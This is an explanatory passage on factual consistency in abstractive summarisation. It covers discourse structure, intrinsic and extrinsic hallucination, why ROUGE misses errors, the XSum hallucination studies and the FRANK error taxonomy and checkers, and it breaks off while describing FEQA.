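# Factual consistency in abstractive summarisation: how discourse structure relates to hallucinated content

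## Factual consistency and discourse structure: the basic ideas

Automatic summarisation uses software to turn a long text into a short one. The source may be a news article, a scientific paper or a court opinion, and the summary can run from one sentence to several pages. An extractive summary copies sentences or parts of sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new wording. Language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text, produce abstractive summaries that read well but can contain claims the source does not support. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, note that such a mistake in a summary of a patient information form could put someone at risk.

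A summary is factually consistent if the source supports every statement in it. The simplest error is a single false statement, such as one with a wrong name or date. But a text also has a discourse structure. Its author links statements by cause, contrast, time and reference, and makes some central and others subordinate. A summariser has to cut material, most of which was linked to other parts of the text. The remaining statements may each have a basis in the source but together give a false account, because the summary omits a condition or puts a cause next to the wrong effect.

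The compression ratio measures how much a summariser has cut. It is the length of the source divided by the length of the summary, so a 1,000-word article with a 50-word summary has a ratio of 20. The ratio varies a good deal between kinds of text, and the longest sources do not always have the highest ratios. In the XSum sample that Zhong and Litman (2025) use in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, news articles average 361 words and their one-sentence summaries 20, a ratio of about 18. The government reports in the same paper average 2,008 words and their summaries 391, a ratio of about 5.

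### Consistency, factuality and hallucination

A summary is factually consistent if its source supports what it says, and factual if what it says is true. A summary can have either property without the other. If a newspaper misreports an election result, a summary that repeats the error is consistent but not factual. If a summariser adds a date that the article never gave, the summary is no longer consistent, even if the date is correct.

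Papers use these terms differently. Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from factuality and use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, judge a summary against the source article, so what they call "factuality" is factual consistency.

Hallucination is content that the source does not support, and researchers divide it into two types. Ji and colleagues illustrate these with a short news text about vaccines. In the text, the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. The text also mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, without naming a country. A summary that adds that China has started them contains an extrinsic hallucination,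 because the source neither confirms this nor rules it out. The addition may be true, and Ji and colleagues note that added background can sometimes help a reader. In summarisation, though, they find very little tolerance for it, because a reader who has only the summary cannot tell which statements came from the source.

Their definition of intrinsic hallucination requires a contradiction of the source. A slightly wider definition counts any distortion of the source's content, so it also includes summaries that distort the source without directly contradicting it, as some discourse errors do.

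### A sentence as a tree

Take an invented sentence from a report on a drug trial:

> The drug reduced pain, but only in patients under 50, because older patients stopped taking it.

It contains an effect, a limit on the effect, and a reason for the limit. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) represents this kind of arrangement as a tree. Mann and Thompson (1988) gave the theory its standard form in *Rhetorical Structure Theory*. RST grew out of attempts in the early 1980s to program computers to write text. According to *Intro to RST* on the RST site, the linguists involved could find no account of discourse detailed enough to guide such a program.

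An analyst first divides the text into elementary discourse units (EDUs), which are usually clauses. The drug sentence has three:

1. The drug reduced pain,
2. but only in patients under 50,
3. because older patients stopped taking it.

(Unit 2 has no verb of its own. It is short for "but it did so only in patients under 50", and a strict segmenter might leave it joined to unit 1.)

The analyst then joins neighbouring units by named relations. Mann and Thompson list 23, among them Cause (in several varieties), Condition, Concession, Evidence and Elaboration. In most relations one part, the nucleus, matters more to the writer's purpose than the other, the satellite. *Theoretical Models of Discourse Relations*, a textbook chapter, describes a deletion test in which a text remains understandable, though incomplete, without its satellites but makes no sense without its nuclei. A few relations,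 such as Contrast, have two nuclei of equal weight.

Each relation has a definition that the analyst can check against the text. For the variety called Non-volitional Cause, the RST site's *Relation Definitions* require that the nucleus is not a deliberate action, that the satellite caused it, and that the nucleus is the more central of the two; the writer's aim must be that the reader recognises the cause. Units 2 and 3 fit. Nobody decided that the drug should work only in younger patients. That outcome is the nucleus, and the older patients' stopping is the satellite that accounts for it. The pair as a whole then stands in contrast to unit 1, which gives this tree:

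- Contrast
  - nucleus: unit 1, the drug reduced pain
  - nucleus: Non-volitional Cause
    - nucleus: unit 2, only in patients under 50
    - satellite: unit 3, older patients stopped taking it

*Improving summarization through rhetorical parsing tuning* (Marcu, 1998) provides a precedent for this reading. It includes the tree of a passage about Mars in which one sentence has the same structure: the midday sun can thaw ice, *but* the water would evaporate at once, *because* of the low air pressure. The first two units are again the nuclei of a Contrast, and the reason is a satellite.

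Other readings are possible. "Only in patients under 50" does not fit the classical definition of a Condition, although it looks like one, because the definition covers only situations that are hypothetical or have yet to happen, and this trial is over. An analyst could more plausibly call unit 2 an Elaboration, a further detail about the effect in unit 1, which would make it a satellite. *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure* accepts as part of the method that two readers may draw somewhat different trees, both legitimate, but the difference has consequences for a summariser.

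### Summaries made from nuclei

If nuclei carry the most important content, a program can shorten a text by keeping them and cutting satellites. *Abstract Generation based on Rhetorical Structure Extraction* (Ono, Sumita and Miike, 1994) describes a system that did this for Japanese texts, using whole sentences as units. The system penalised the less important side of each relation and cut the branches with the most penalty points. Marcu used clauses as units and passed each nucleus up the tree, so that the units that rose closest to the root went into the summary first.

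On the tree above, Marcu's procedure ranks units 1 and 2 together at the top and unit 3 below them. The resulting summary, "The drug reduced pain, but only in patients under 50", is consistent with the source. On the tree with an Elaboration, only unit 1 is at the top, and the shortest summary is "The drug reduced pain." This summary omits the age limit, even though the program followed its rule correctly and copied every word from the source.

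In *From discourse structures to text summaries* (1997), Marcu tested how well nuclei match what readers consider important. Thirteen judges rated the 160 units of five *Scientific American* texts, and most of the judges agreed on 36 units as very important. Two analysts independently drew RST trees for the same texts. Of the units ranked highest in the trees, 66% were among the judges' choices, and they covered 56% of those choices. Random selection scored about 26% on both measures. Position in the tree is therefore informative, but it missed more than two fifths of what the judges thought a summary had to contain. Zhong and Litman have since used such positions as scores that help to find errors in finished summaries.

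Programs also have to recover the tree from the text, and many relations have no connective such as "because" to mark them. Ono and colleagues' abstracts of technical papers, at a compression ratio of about 4, contained 74% of the sentences readers had picked as most important. The figure was 60% for newspaper editorials, even though the abstracts were longer relative to the source. The researchers attributed the gap to the fact that editorials leave most of their relations unexpressed.

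Readers infer such relations even when the text doesn't state them. In a passage about Charles Darwin discussed on the RST site, one sentence describes him as seeing himself as a geologist, and the next mentions his significant contribution to geology. Readers take the contribution as evidence, although nothing in the wording presents it that way. A summarisation program that places two sentences side by side may therefore suggest a link between them, even without a linking word.

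Coreference also ties a text together. Two expressions corefer when they stand for the same thing, as "it" and "the drug" do in the example. Cutting text can leave an expression with nothing to refer to, or make it refer to something else. Suppose a summary reads "The drug reduced pain in patients under 50. They stopped taking it." The second sentence follows the source almost word for word, but "they" now means the younger patients, whereas in the source the older patients stopped.

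### Three ways to get the drug trial wrong

Here are three faulty summaries of the sentence about the drug.

A summary can add a fact that is not in the source, as in "The drug reduced pain only in patients under 50, and regulators approved it." The source supports the first half but does not mention regulators, so the second half is an extrinsic hallucination, whether or not any regulator approved the drug.

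**A dropped condition.** "The drug reduces pain" is an intrinsic hallucination in the wider sense, because it distorts the source by leaving out a condition. It makes a general claim about the drug, and a 70-year-old who reads it will draw a conclusion that the trial does not support. This classification is open to argument, since the drug did reduce pain in some patients and the source therefore supports the sentence on a very literal reading.

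In the summary sentence "Older patients stopped taking the drug because it reduced pain", both clauses and the word "because" have a basis in the source. But in the source, the patients' stopping caused the limited effect, while in the summary it is a result of the pain relief. Pagnoni and colleagues call this a discourse link error, one of seven error types in their classification. In such an error, the summary connects statements by a relation, such as cause or order in time, that they do not have in the source.

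### Why counting shared words is not enough

For a long time the usual way to score a summary was to compare it with one that a person had written. The standard tool is *ROUGE* (2004), a family of measures that count the words and word sequences which a machine's summary shares with a human reference. Its basic form is a proportion:

ROUGE-N = (sequences of N words in the reference that also occur in the summary) ÷ (all sequences of N words in the reference)

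ROUGE-1 counts single words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps, and divides that series' length by the length of the reference.

Suppose the reference is the nine-word sentence "The drug reduced pain only in patients under 50". The table gives the scores of the three faulty summaries and of a fourth that is consistent but uses different words.

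| Summary | Fault | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people younger than 50 had less pain on the drug. | none | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| The drug reduced pain only in patients under 50, and regulators approved it. | added fact | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| The drug reduces pain. | dropped condition | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| Older patients stopped taking the drug because it reduced pain. | moved cause | 5/9 | 4/9 |

The summary with the invented approval gets a perfect score, because it contains the whole reference and extra words don't count against it. Dividing by the length of the summary instead would lower its score to 9/13, but four true extra words would lower it just as much. The summary with the moved cause scores the same as the consistent summary on ROUGE-1 and twice as high on ROUGE-L. The summary with the dropped condition scores low on ROUGE-1, but mainly because it is short.

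Lin, who developed ROUGE, was aware of part of the problem. In workshop slides, Lin (2004) compared "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" with the reference "police killed the gunman". Both get the same ROUGE-N score. ROUGE-L scores the first higher because it takes account of word order: the first sentence has three words in the same order as the reference, and the second has two. But word order is only a rough guide to who did what, and it is even less reliable as a guide to what caused what.

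ROUGE is still useful for checking coverage, since a summary that shares many words with a good reference probably covers the right topics. But as a test of consistency, it also fails in practice. Pagnoni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which scores of this kind did not track human judgements of whether a summary was correct. This weakness also affects research that uses ROUGE to decide which outputs count as errors. In question answering, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that methods for detecting hallucinations looked far better when errors were identified with ROUGE than with a measure closer to human judgement.

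### Checking against the source

The alternative is to compare the summary with the source itself, and researchers do this in four main ways.

- In human annotation, people read the source and mark the statements in the summary that it does not support.
- An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes a passage of the source and a sentence of the summary and scores whether the second follows from the first.
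- A question-answering checker puts the same questions to the summary and to the source and looks for answers that differ.
- A checker based on atomic facts splits the summary into short statements with one piece of information each, and looks for support for each of them separately.

Splitting makes an added fact easy to find, since "Regulators approved the drug" becomes a separate statement that the source doesn't support. It works less well on the moved cause. If the splitter drops the word "because" and produces "Older patients stopped taking the drug" and "The drug reduced pain", the source supports both statements and the error is lost. A splitter that kept the causal claim as a third statement would avoid this.

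Automatic checkers therefore need to be tested too, usually against human labels. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) tested a range of measures this way on dialogue and question answering, and found that only OpenAI's language model GPT-4, used as a judge, consistently agreed with people.

A common measure in such tests is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen consistent summary a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Ties count as half. Suppose a checker scores three consistent summaries at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two inconsistent ones at 0.6 and 0.2. The consistent summary has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

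The ROUGE-1 scores in the table can serve as a second exercise. The consistent summary scores 5/9, which is lower than the summary with the added fact, higher than the one with the dropped condition and equal to the one with the moved cause. Counting the tie as half a point, that gives 1.5 points out of 3, or an AUC of 50%. ROUGE-1 therefore does no better than chance on these four summaries, though four invented examples prove nothing about ROUGE in general.

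AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so computing it doesn't require a pass mark, although using a checker in practice does. The checker in the first example classifies three of its five summaries correctly with a pass mark of 0.5 and four with a pass mark of 0.3, but its AUC is 83% in both cases.

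## One-sentence news summaries: how often models invented facts

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google (2020) had trained annotators compare 2,500 one-sentence summaries with the BBC news articles they summarised. Journalists had written 500 of the summaries and four models the other 2,000. The annotators found unsupported content in more than 70% of each model's summaries and in 77% of the journalists'. The models all date from before 2022, so their rates are out of date, but the journalists' result suggests a fault in the training data that affected a whole generation of summarisers.

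### How XSum was built

The summaries come from XSum (short for "extreme summarisation"), a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each article opened with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, identified this sentence by its HTML label and used it as the summary, with the rest of the article as the source.

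Using an article's opening sentence as its summary is an easy way to collect summaries, but the journalist wrote that sentence to begin the article, and the text below relies on it. News writers tend to give a person's full name and office at first mention and a short form afterwards. Removing the opening sentence can therefore remove the start of a coreference chain, so that "Mr Smith" remains in the source while his first name and job appear only in the summary.

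*XL-Sum* (2021), which describes a similar dataset in 44 languages, contains some evidence of this. About a third of its summaries had information that a reader could not infer from the article, and in over 75% of these cases that information included first names, job titles or spelled-out acronyms. The same evaluation found extra information in 72% of XSum's summaries and no contradictions.

Some summaries add harmless details that the article doesn't state. In a longer paper, *What is this Article about?* (2019), Narayan, Cohen and Lapata include an article about a plane that killed two people on a beach. The summary says the beach is in Portugal. The article never mentions Portugal, but readers can infer it because the article places the beach south-west of Lisbon.

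XSum summaries also contain additions that no reader could infer from the source. Training raises the probability the model gives to each word of the journalist's sentence. If that sentence contains a year that the source lacks, the model can improve its score only by producing the year anyway. The training objective treats all words the same, whether or not the source supports them. So the model learns that such sentences contain names, offices, places and dates, and it supplies likely ones.

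Estimates of how many XSum references contain unsupported content depend on the definition. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, read 200 pairs and found missing support in 55%, a figure that includes two incomplete summaries. Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *CaPE*, used an automatic filter that checks whether the summary's named entities, such as people, places and dates, occur in the source, and only 24.6% of the training pairs passed.

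### What the annotators did

Maynez and colleagues randomly selected 500 articles from XSum's test set and collected the journalist's one-sentence summary of each, along with one summary from each of four models.

- PtGen, a recurrent network, can copy words from the source.
- TConvS2S is a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics.
- TranS2S is a Transformer, the design behind present language models, with no training before XSum.
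- BertS2S has the same design, but starts from BERT, a model that had already learned from a large body of text.

(A fifth model, based on GPT-2, scored so badly on automatic measures that the researchers left it out.)

Three annotators read each summary with its article and labelled every stretch of words that the article did not support as intrinsic or extrinsic. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. PtGen's summary called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel is an extrinsic hallucination because it does not appear in the article. TranS2S described his Labour rival, Sadiq Khan, as a "former London mayor". This is an intrinsic hallucination because it combines terms from the article into a claim the article does not make. The journalist's own summary included the year of the election, 2016, which is extrinsic but correct.

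A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.67 and 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

In a second task, the annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the hallucinated summaries were true. The researchers left out the journalists' sentences, which they presumed were true. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged the whole summary true. The task covered 1,869 of the 2,000 model summaries, but only about 1,530 count as hallucinated if all three annotators had to agree. The task must therefore have included summaries that only one or two annotators had marked as hallucinated. By that looser standard, 93% of the models' summaries contained a hallucination.

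| Summaries by | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% | not judged |
| BertS2S | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% | 34.7% |
| PtGen | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% | 25.3% |

Most hallucinations were extrinsic, and Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of these were erroneous. Their detailed figures support this for the four models combined, since only about 6% of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were true. For BertS2S alone, 10.3% were true, so just under 90% were erroneous. "Erroneous" here includes summaries that the annotators could not confirm or did not agree on.

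The journalists added outside information about as often as the models did, but they knew the story. The models had learned to add the same kind of detail without having the facts. However, the models produced intrinsic hallucinations more than twice as often as the journalists, and some of the journalists' cases were mild, such as writing "President Obama" when the article mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them. Flawed reference summaries therefore can't explain most of the models' intrinsic hallucinations.

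### Which automatic scores agreed with the annotators

Maynez and colleagues also compared the human judgements with automatic scores using Spearman's correlation, where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Scores from an entailment model, trained on pairs of single sentences rather than news summaries, had a correlation of 0.43 with the judgements of faithfulness. The correlation was 0.20 for ROUGE-1, 0.16 for ROUGE-L and 0.19 for BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling. All four scores correlated less with the judgements of whether summaries were true in the world, at 0.26 for entailment and 0.11 to 0.13 for the other three.

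ROUGE and BERTScore both compare a summary with the journalist's sentence, so on XSum a model scores higher if it guesses the journalist's additions. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that ROUGE-L had a slight tendency to rank less faithful systems higher on XSum, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.27 between ROUGE-L and faithfulness. The correlation was 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset that uses the news websites' own bullet-point highlights as summaries.

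A question-answering checker did worst, at 0.04. It generated its questions from the summary, and many were too easy. One false summary gave "the loss of a coal mine" as the cause of a coal mine's collapse. The checker's question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer was "coal" in both the summary and the article.

Maynez and colleagues also used entailment scores to choose among the four models' summaries of each article. Of the summaries with the highest scores, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They warn that the score is easy to exploit because an article always entails its own first sentence, even when that sentence is a poor summary.

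### When the invention is true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, found what looks like the opposite. They labelled all 2,838 named entities in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a stronger pretrained model. The source supported 1,921 of these (68%), and 55 (2%) misused something from the source. The other 862 were extrinsic, meaning they were not in the source. Just over half of those (441, or 16% of all entities) were true, and 421 (15%) were false or impossible to confirm.

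One article, for instance, referred only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Another summary correctly said an abandoned chameleon was in a Cardiff park, though the article gave only the park's name. But BART misnamed the Sydney café where a gunman had held hostages.

Cao and colleagues then built a detector to separate the true inventions from the false ones. It hides one entity in a finished summary and computes two probabilities for the hidden words:

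prior = P(entity | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(entity | rest of the summary, source)

The prior probability of an entity comes from a general language model. The posterior comes from a second model, trained on XSum articles and their reference summaries to fill in a missing entity. If a name has several parts, the detector multiplies their probabilities. The idea is that the source should make a correct entity likely and give no support to a false one.

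| Prior | Posterior | What the combination implies |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | Neither the wording nor the source points to the entity, so it is probably a false invention. |
| low | high | The source makes the entity likely. The article either states it or deals with something that goes with it. |
| high | high | The wording alone suggests the entity and the source fits it. It is probably true, whether or not the article states it. |
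| high | low | The entity is a natural guess for such a sentence, but the source counts against it. |

Supported entities and true inventions both tend to have high posteriors (0.76 and 0.60 on average, compared with 0.13 for false inventions), so the detector also checks whether the entity occurs in the source. It then finds the 20 most similar entities in a hand-labelled set and uses their labels to classify the entity.

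The detector correctly classified 91% of the test entities as true or false, compared with 81% when every entity absent from the source was treated as false. On the simpler task of detecting whether an entity was hallucinated, using the two probabilities was barely more accurate than only checking whether the entity appeared in the source (93.1% against 92.9%). When the detector had to sort entities into supported, hallucinated but true, and hallucinated but false, it recognised only 56% of those in the last group.

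The posterior also depends on the second model's training data, so it does not measure truth directly. When Cao and colleagues trained that model on CNN/DailyMail instead, many of the invented details that were true had a very low posterior. They concluded that BART had learned much of this background knowledge from XSum's training articles. This knowledge is about the people and places in BBC news of those years, and some of it will be wrong for later articles, for example after someone leaves office.

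### Reconciling the two results

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a summary count as false however many true ones it had, while Cao and colleagues judged entities one at a time. BART's summaries had about 3.5 entities each. If every summary had that number and inventions occurred independently, 72% of summaries would contain at least one invention, which is close to the rates in the earlier study. In about 40% of those summaries, all the inventions would be true. Judging whole summaries instead of single entities therefore lowers the true share from about half to 40%, which is still far above 6%.

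The models also differ. Of the extrinsic hallucinations, 3.5% were true for PtGen and 10.3% for BertS2S, the only pretrained model of the four. BART was stronger still. Annotation also matters, because the earlier study counted a summary as true only if three people agreed.

Cao and colleagues also looked only at entities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, found from the earlier annotations that entities and numbers accounted for 57% of the hallucinated summaries from BertS2S and 80% of those from TranS2S. The rest had other faults, such as false claims about events. A summary can make such claims using names from the article, for example by getting wrong who did what. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, included these claims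 when they examined 100 BART summaries from XSum. They found that 40% of the errors were intrinsic, compared with only 6% of the unsupported entities in Cao and colleagues' count.

The two studies are therefore compatible. About half of the names, dates and similar details that BART invented were true, but most summaries with an invention probably still contained something false. Both teams argue that a summary may include true background, and removing it can introduce errors. Chen and colleagues replaced invented entities with others of the same type from the article. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, the faithful share rose from 24% to 60%, but intrinsic hallucinations rose from 2% to 29%. In one summary, the program changed Helmut Kohl's correct age at death, 87, to 39.

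### Was compression to blame?

XSum combines extreme shortening, heavy rewording and reference summaries that contain outside facts. Maynez and colleagues did not vary these separately, so their study can't show how much of the error comes from shortening. They argued that a problem on XSum must also exist for datasets with longer summaries, where discourse makes the task harder. The error rate, at least, turned out to be much lower there. Goyal and Durrett report errors in only 14% of a set of model summaries from CNN/DailyMail.

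Compression ratios don't account for this gap. Based on Narayan and colleagues' figures, the ratio is 18.5 for XSum, 16.6 for the CNN articles and 12 for the DailyMail articles. Flawed references aren't associated with high compression either. Tejaswin and colleagues also checked Gigaword, which uses headlines as summaries of very short news texts.

| Dataset | Compression ratio | References with missing support |
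|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 3.9 | 44.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 13.5 | 18% |
| XSum | 17.8 | 55% |

Cao and colleagues found more direct evidence that the references contribute to invented facts. They trained BART on sets of 50,000 XSum pairs that differed in the share of references naming entities absent from the source. As that share rose, the proportion of true entities in the model's summaries fell, as estimated by the researchers' own detector, while ROUGE scores rose.

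Zhang and colleagues asked Instruct Davinci, a 2022 OpenAI model, to summarise XSum articles in one sentence, and human raters judged 97% of the summaries faithful. When the prompt also contained five XSum articles with their reference summaries, the figure dropped to 77%. The same change made almost no difference on CNN/DailyMail (99% without examples, 98% with them). Pegasus, an older model trained on XSum, scored 57% on that dataset, and the reference summaries themselves scored 37%. Asking for one sentence was therefore not enough to cause frequent invention. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of unfaithful references from that of rewording, though, because the XSum examples also demonstrate a freer style, and Instruct Davinci otherwise stayed much closer to the source's wording than human writers did.

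Cleaning the training data reduces invented facts, but it also makes the summaries match the references less closely. When Choubey and colleagues trained BART only on the quarter of XSum that passed their filter, its summaries contained about a fifth fewer of the entities in the reference summaries. Some of the lost entities may have been inventions that matched the journalist's, but ROUGE-2 also fell by 18%. Another method drops the training examples that a model predicts least well, on the assumption that those are the flawed ones. According to *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024), this reduces invented entities but leaves many, because flawed examples are not always harder to predict than sound ones.

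Shortening does cause errors, and they are easier to see on CNN/DailyMail, where invention is rare. Goyal and Durrett found that most errors there were intrinsic and came from compressing or merging sentences. One summary put two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip to the islands. The people, the place and the medical condition come from the article, but the summary omits the order of events that connected them. This error would count as intrinsic in Maynez and colleagues' scheme, which has no separate label for a wrong link in time or cause.

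## The FRANK study: which errors are errors of discourse, and which measures miss them

FRANK, by Pagnoni and colleagues, is a set of 2,250 machine-written news summaries with errors labelled by type, including a separate category for wrong links between statements. They used the labels to test which kinds of error the automatic measures of the time could detect. Only one of the four published checkers they tested showed any clear ability to detect errors of discourse. But the data contain few such errors, and most of them concern pronouns and other references rather than links of cause or time.

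### Seven types of error

Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate their error types with a text about vaccines that Ji and colleagues later reused. According to the text, the US regulator (the FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after the outbreak of 2014. To produce it, scientists had to sequence the DNA of the virus, then identify possible vaccines, and finally show successful clinical trials. The text adds that scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year. The examples below are slightly reworded.

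| Group | Error type | What is wrong | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one statement | Predicate | the action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Inside one statement | Entity | who or what takes part | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Inside one statement | Circumstance | the time, place or manner | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
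| Discourse | Coreference | a pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing | The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
| Discourse | Discourse link | the relation between statements | Scientists first run successful human trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. |
| Not verifiable | Out of article | the source lacks the information | China has already started trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. |
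| Not verifiable | Grammatical | the sentence makes no sense | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

The first group comes from frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event as a predicate with its participants and circumstances. An entity error can also be a swap of roles, as when a summary presents the person who did something as the person it happened to. The second group draws on RST and related work on discourse. In the coreference example, "they" has no referent because the summary never mentions the scientists. In the discourse link example, both steps come from the source, but their order is wrong. Out of article errors are what earlier studies called extrinsic hallucinations.

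### How the annotators labelled the summaries

Pagnoni and colleagues took 250 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. They collected summaries from five systems for the CNN/DailyMail articles and from four for the XSum articles, the same four that Maynez and colleagues had studied.

Three crowd workers judged each of the 4,942 sentences in these summaries. They saw each sentence within its summary, which they needed to notice errors that involve two sentences. If they found that the article did not support the sentence, they chose one or more error types.

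Workers first completed a tutorial and had to score at least 85% on a test. During the task, the researchers inserted altered sentences and blocked workers who did badly on them. The alterations were negations, swapped pronouns, scrambled words or sentences from other articles, but never false links between statements. The checks during the task therefore did not measure how reliably workers spotted discourse link errors.

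Annotators agreed well on whether a sentence had an error, but less on which error it was. For the first question, Fleiss' kappa was 0.58, and on average 91% of annotators sided with the majority. The majority also agreed closely with an expert on a sample of 201 sentences (Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was 0.86). For error type, measured only on sentences that all three annotators had marked as wrong, kappa was 0.39, and 74% sided with the majority.

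Coreference errors were especially easy to overlook. When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third had seen no error in 69.7% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read the article knows who "they" are and doesn't notice that the summary never introduces them. FRANK therefore probably undercounts coreference errors, which may do more harm to readers who have only the summary.

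### Where the errors were

Overall, 60% of the summaries contained at least one error. The rate was 92% on XSum and 43% on CNN/DailyMail, where it varied widely between systems. The last three columns of the table below give the share of each system's faulty summaries that contained each type of error.

| System on CNN/DailyMail | Summaries with an error | Entity | Coreference | Discourse link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
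| Seq2Seq, a basic recurrent network | 74.8% | 46% | 15% | 5% |
| Bottom-Up, which first selects phrases to copy | 62.6% | 56% | 17% | 9% |
| BERTSum, pretrained | 27.2% | 37% | 23% | 3% |
| PtGen, which can copy from the source | 26.5% | 46% | 39% | 0% |
| BART, pretrained | 23.8% | 25% | 33% | 4% |

(The paper's running text gives 23% for BERTSum and 27% for BART, the reverse of its detailed figures, which the table follows.)

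On XSum, out-of-article errors were the most common type for every system, followed by entity errors. Annotators found almost no discourse errors, at 1% or less for each of the two types. Pagnoni and colleagues explain this by the length of the summaries. A single sentence has no previous sentence for a pronoun to refer to, and it often makes only one main statement, so there is little to link. But one sentence can also contain two statements with a false link between them, as in the researchers' example about human trials and DNA, so the low rate on XSum doesn't show that short summaries are safe from discourse errors.

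Pagnoni and colleagues also report that discourse errors made up a larger share of the two pretrained models' errors, because these models had improved mainly on errors within single statements. For example, multiplying the columns of the table shows that about 34% of all Seq2Seq summaries had an entity error, compared with 6% of BART's. The proportion with a coreference error fell only from about 11% to 8%, so these errors accounted for a third of BART's faulty summaries, compared with a seventh of Seq2Seq's.

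Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though. PtGen had no pretraining, yet it had the highest share of coreference errors. On CNN/DailyMail it tends to copy long passages, often whole sentences. Copying preserves the facts inside a sentence, but the sentence may contain a pronoun whose antecedent wasn't copied. Systems that make few errors inside statements thus seem to have a high share of discourse errors, whether they avoid the errors inside statements by pretraining or by copying.

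These percentages are based on small samples. The error rates can't come from all 250 articles in each set, because each article would then count for 0.4 percentage points, making a rate of 26.5% impossible. The rates exactly fit samples of 147 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 98 from XSum. BART's percentages by error type fit a total of 24 faulty summaries, eight with a coreference error and one with a discourse link error.

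### How the four checkers work

**FactCC** is a classifier trained on artificial errors. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, began with sentences from news articles. They made correct variants by translating a sentence into another language and back. They made incorrect ones by swapping a name, number or pronoun for another, or by adding or removing a "not". This gave them about a million training examples without human labelling. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model BERT to classify a sentence as consistent or inconsistent with an article. On 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, its accuracy was 74%, with both classes weighted equally. The same model trained on ordinary entailment data reached 52%. In the FRANK tests, a summary's score was the average of the labels for its sentences.

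**DAE** (dependency arc entailment) checks smaller units. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, use a parser to divide a sentence into arcs, each of which joins two words by a grammatical relation. In "The FDA rejected the vaccine", one arc joins "rejected" to its subject, "FDA", and another joins it to its object, "vaccine". A classifier estimates for each arc the probability that the source supports the relation, and the sentence gets the average:

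DAE score = (sum of the probabilities for all arcs) ÷ (number of arcs)

Strictly, one unsupported arc is enough to make a sentence inconsistent. Goyal and Durrett therefore tried using the lowest arc probability as the sentence's score, but the results were unstable. To get training labels from paraphrases, they treated the arcs of a good paraphrase as supported and new arcs in the worst outputs of a paraphrasing program as unsupported.

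DAE can in principle detect some false links. In "Older patients stopped taking the drug because it reduced pain", an arc joins the two clauses, and a classifier could reject it. But if the parser finds nine arcs, and the classifier gives this one 0 and the other eight 1, the sentence still scores 8/9, or 0.89. Arcs also never connect separate sentences, so DAE cannot represent the order of two sentences.

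**FEQA and QAGS** use questions. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, give the example of a summary that says the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a match. FEQA works in four steps:

1. It hides a name or noun phrase in the summary sentence, here "Dean Marney".
2. A language model turns the sentence into a question to which the hidden phrase is the answer.
3. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the source. In this case it finds "Ross Wallace", the player whom the article names alongside Reid.
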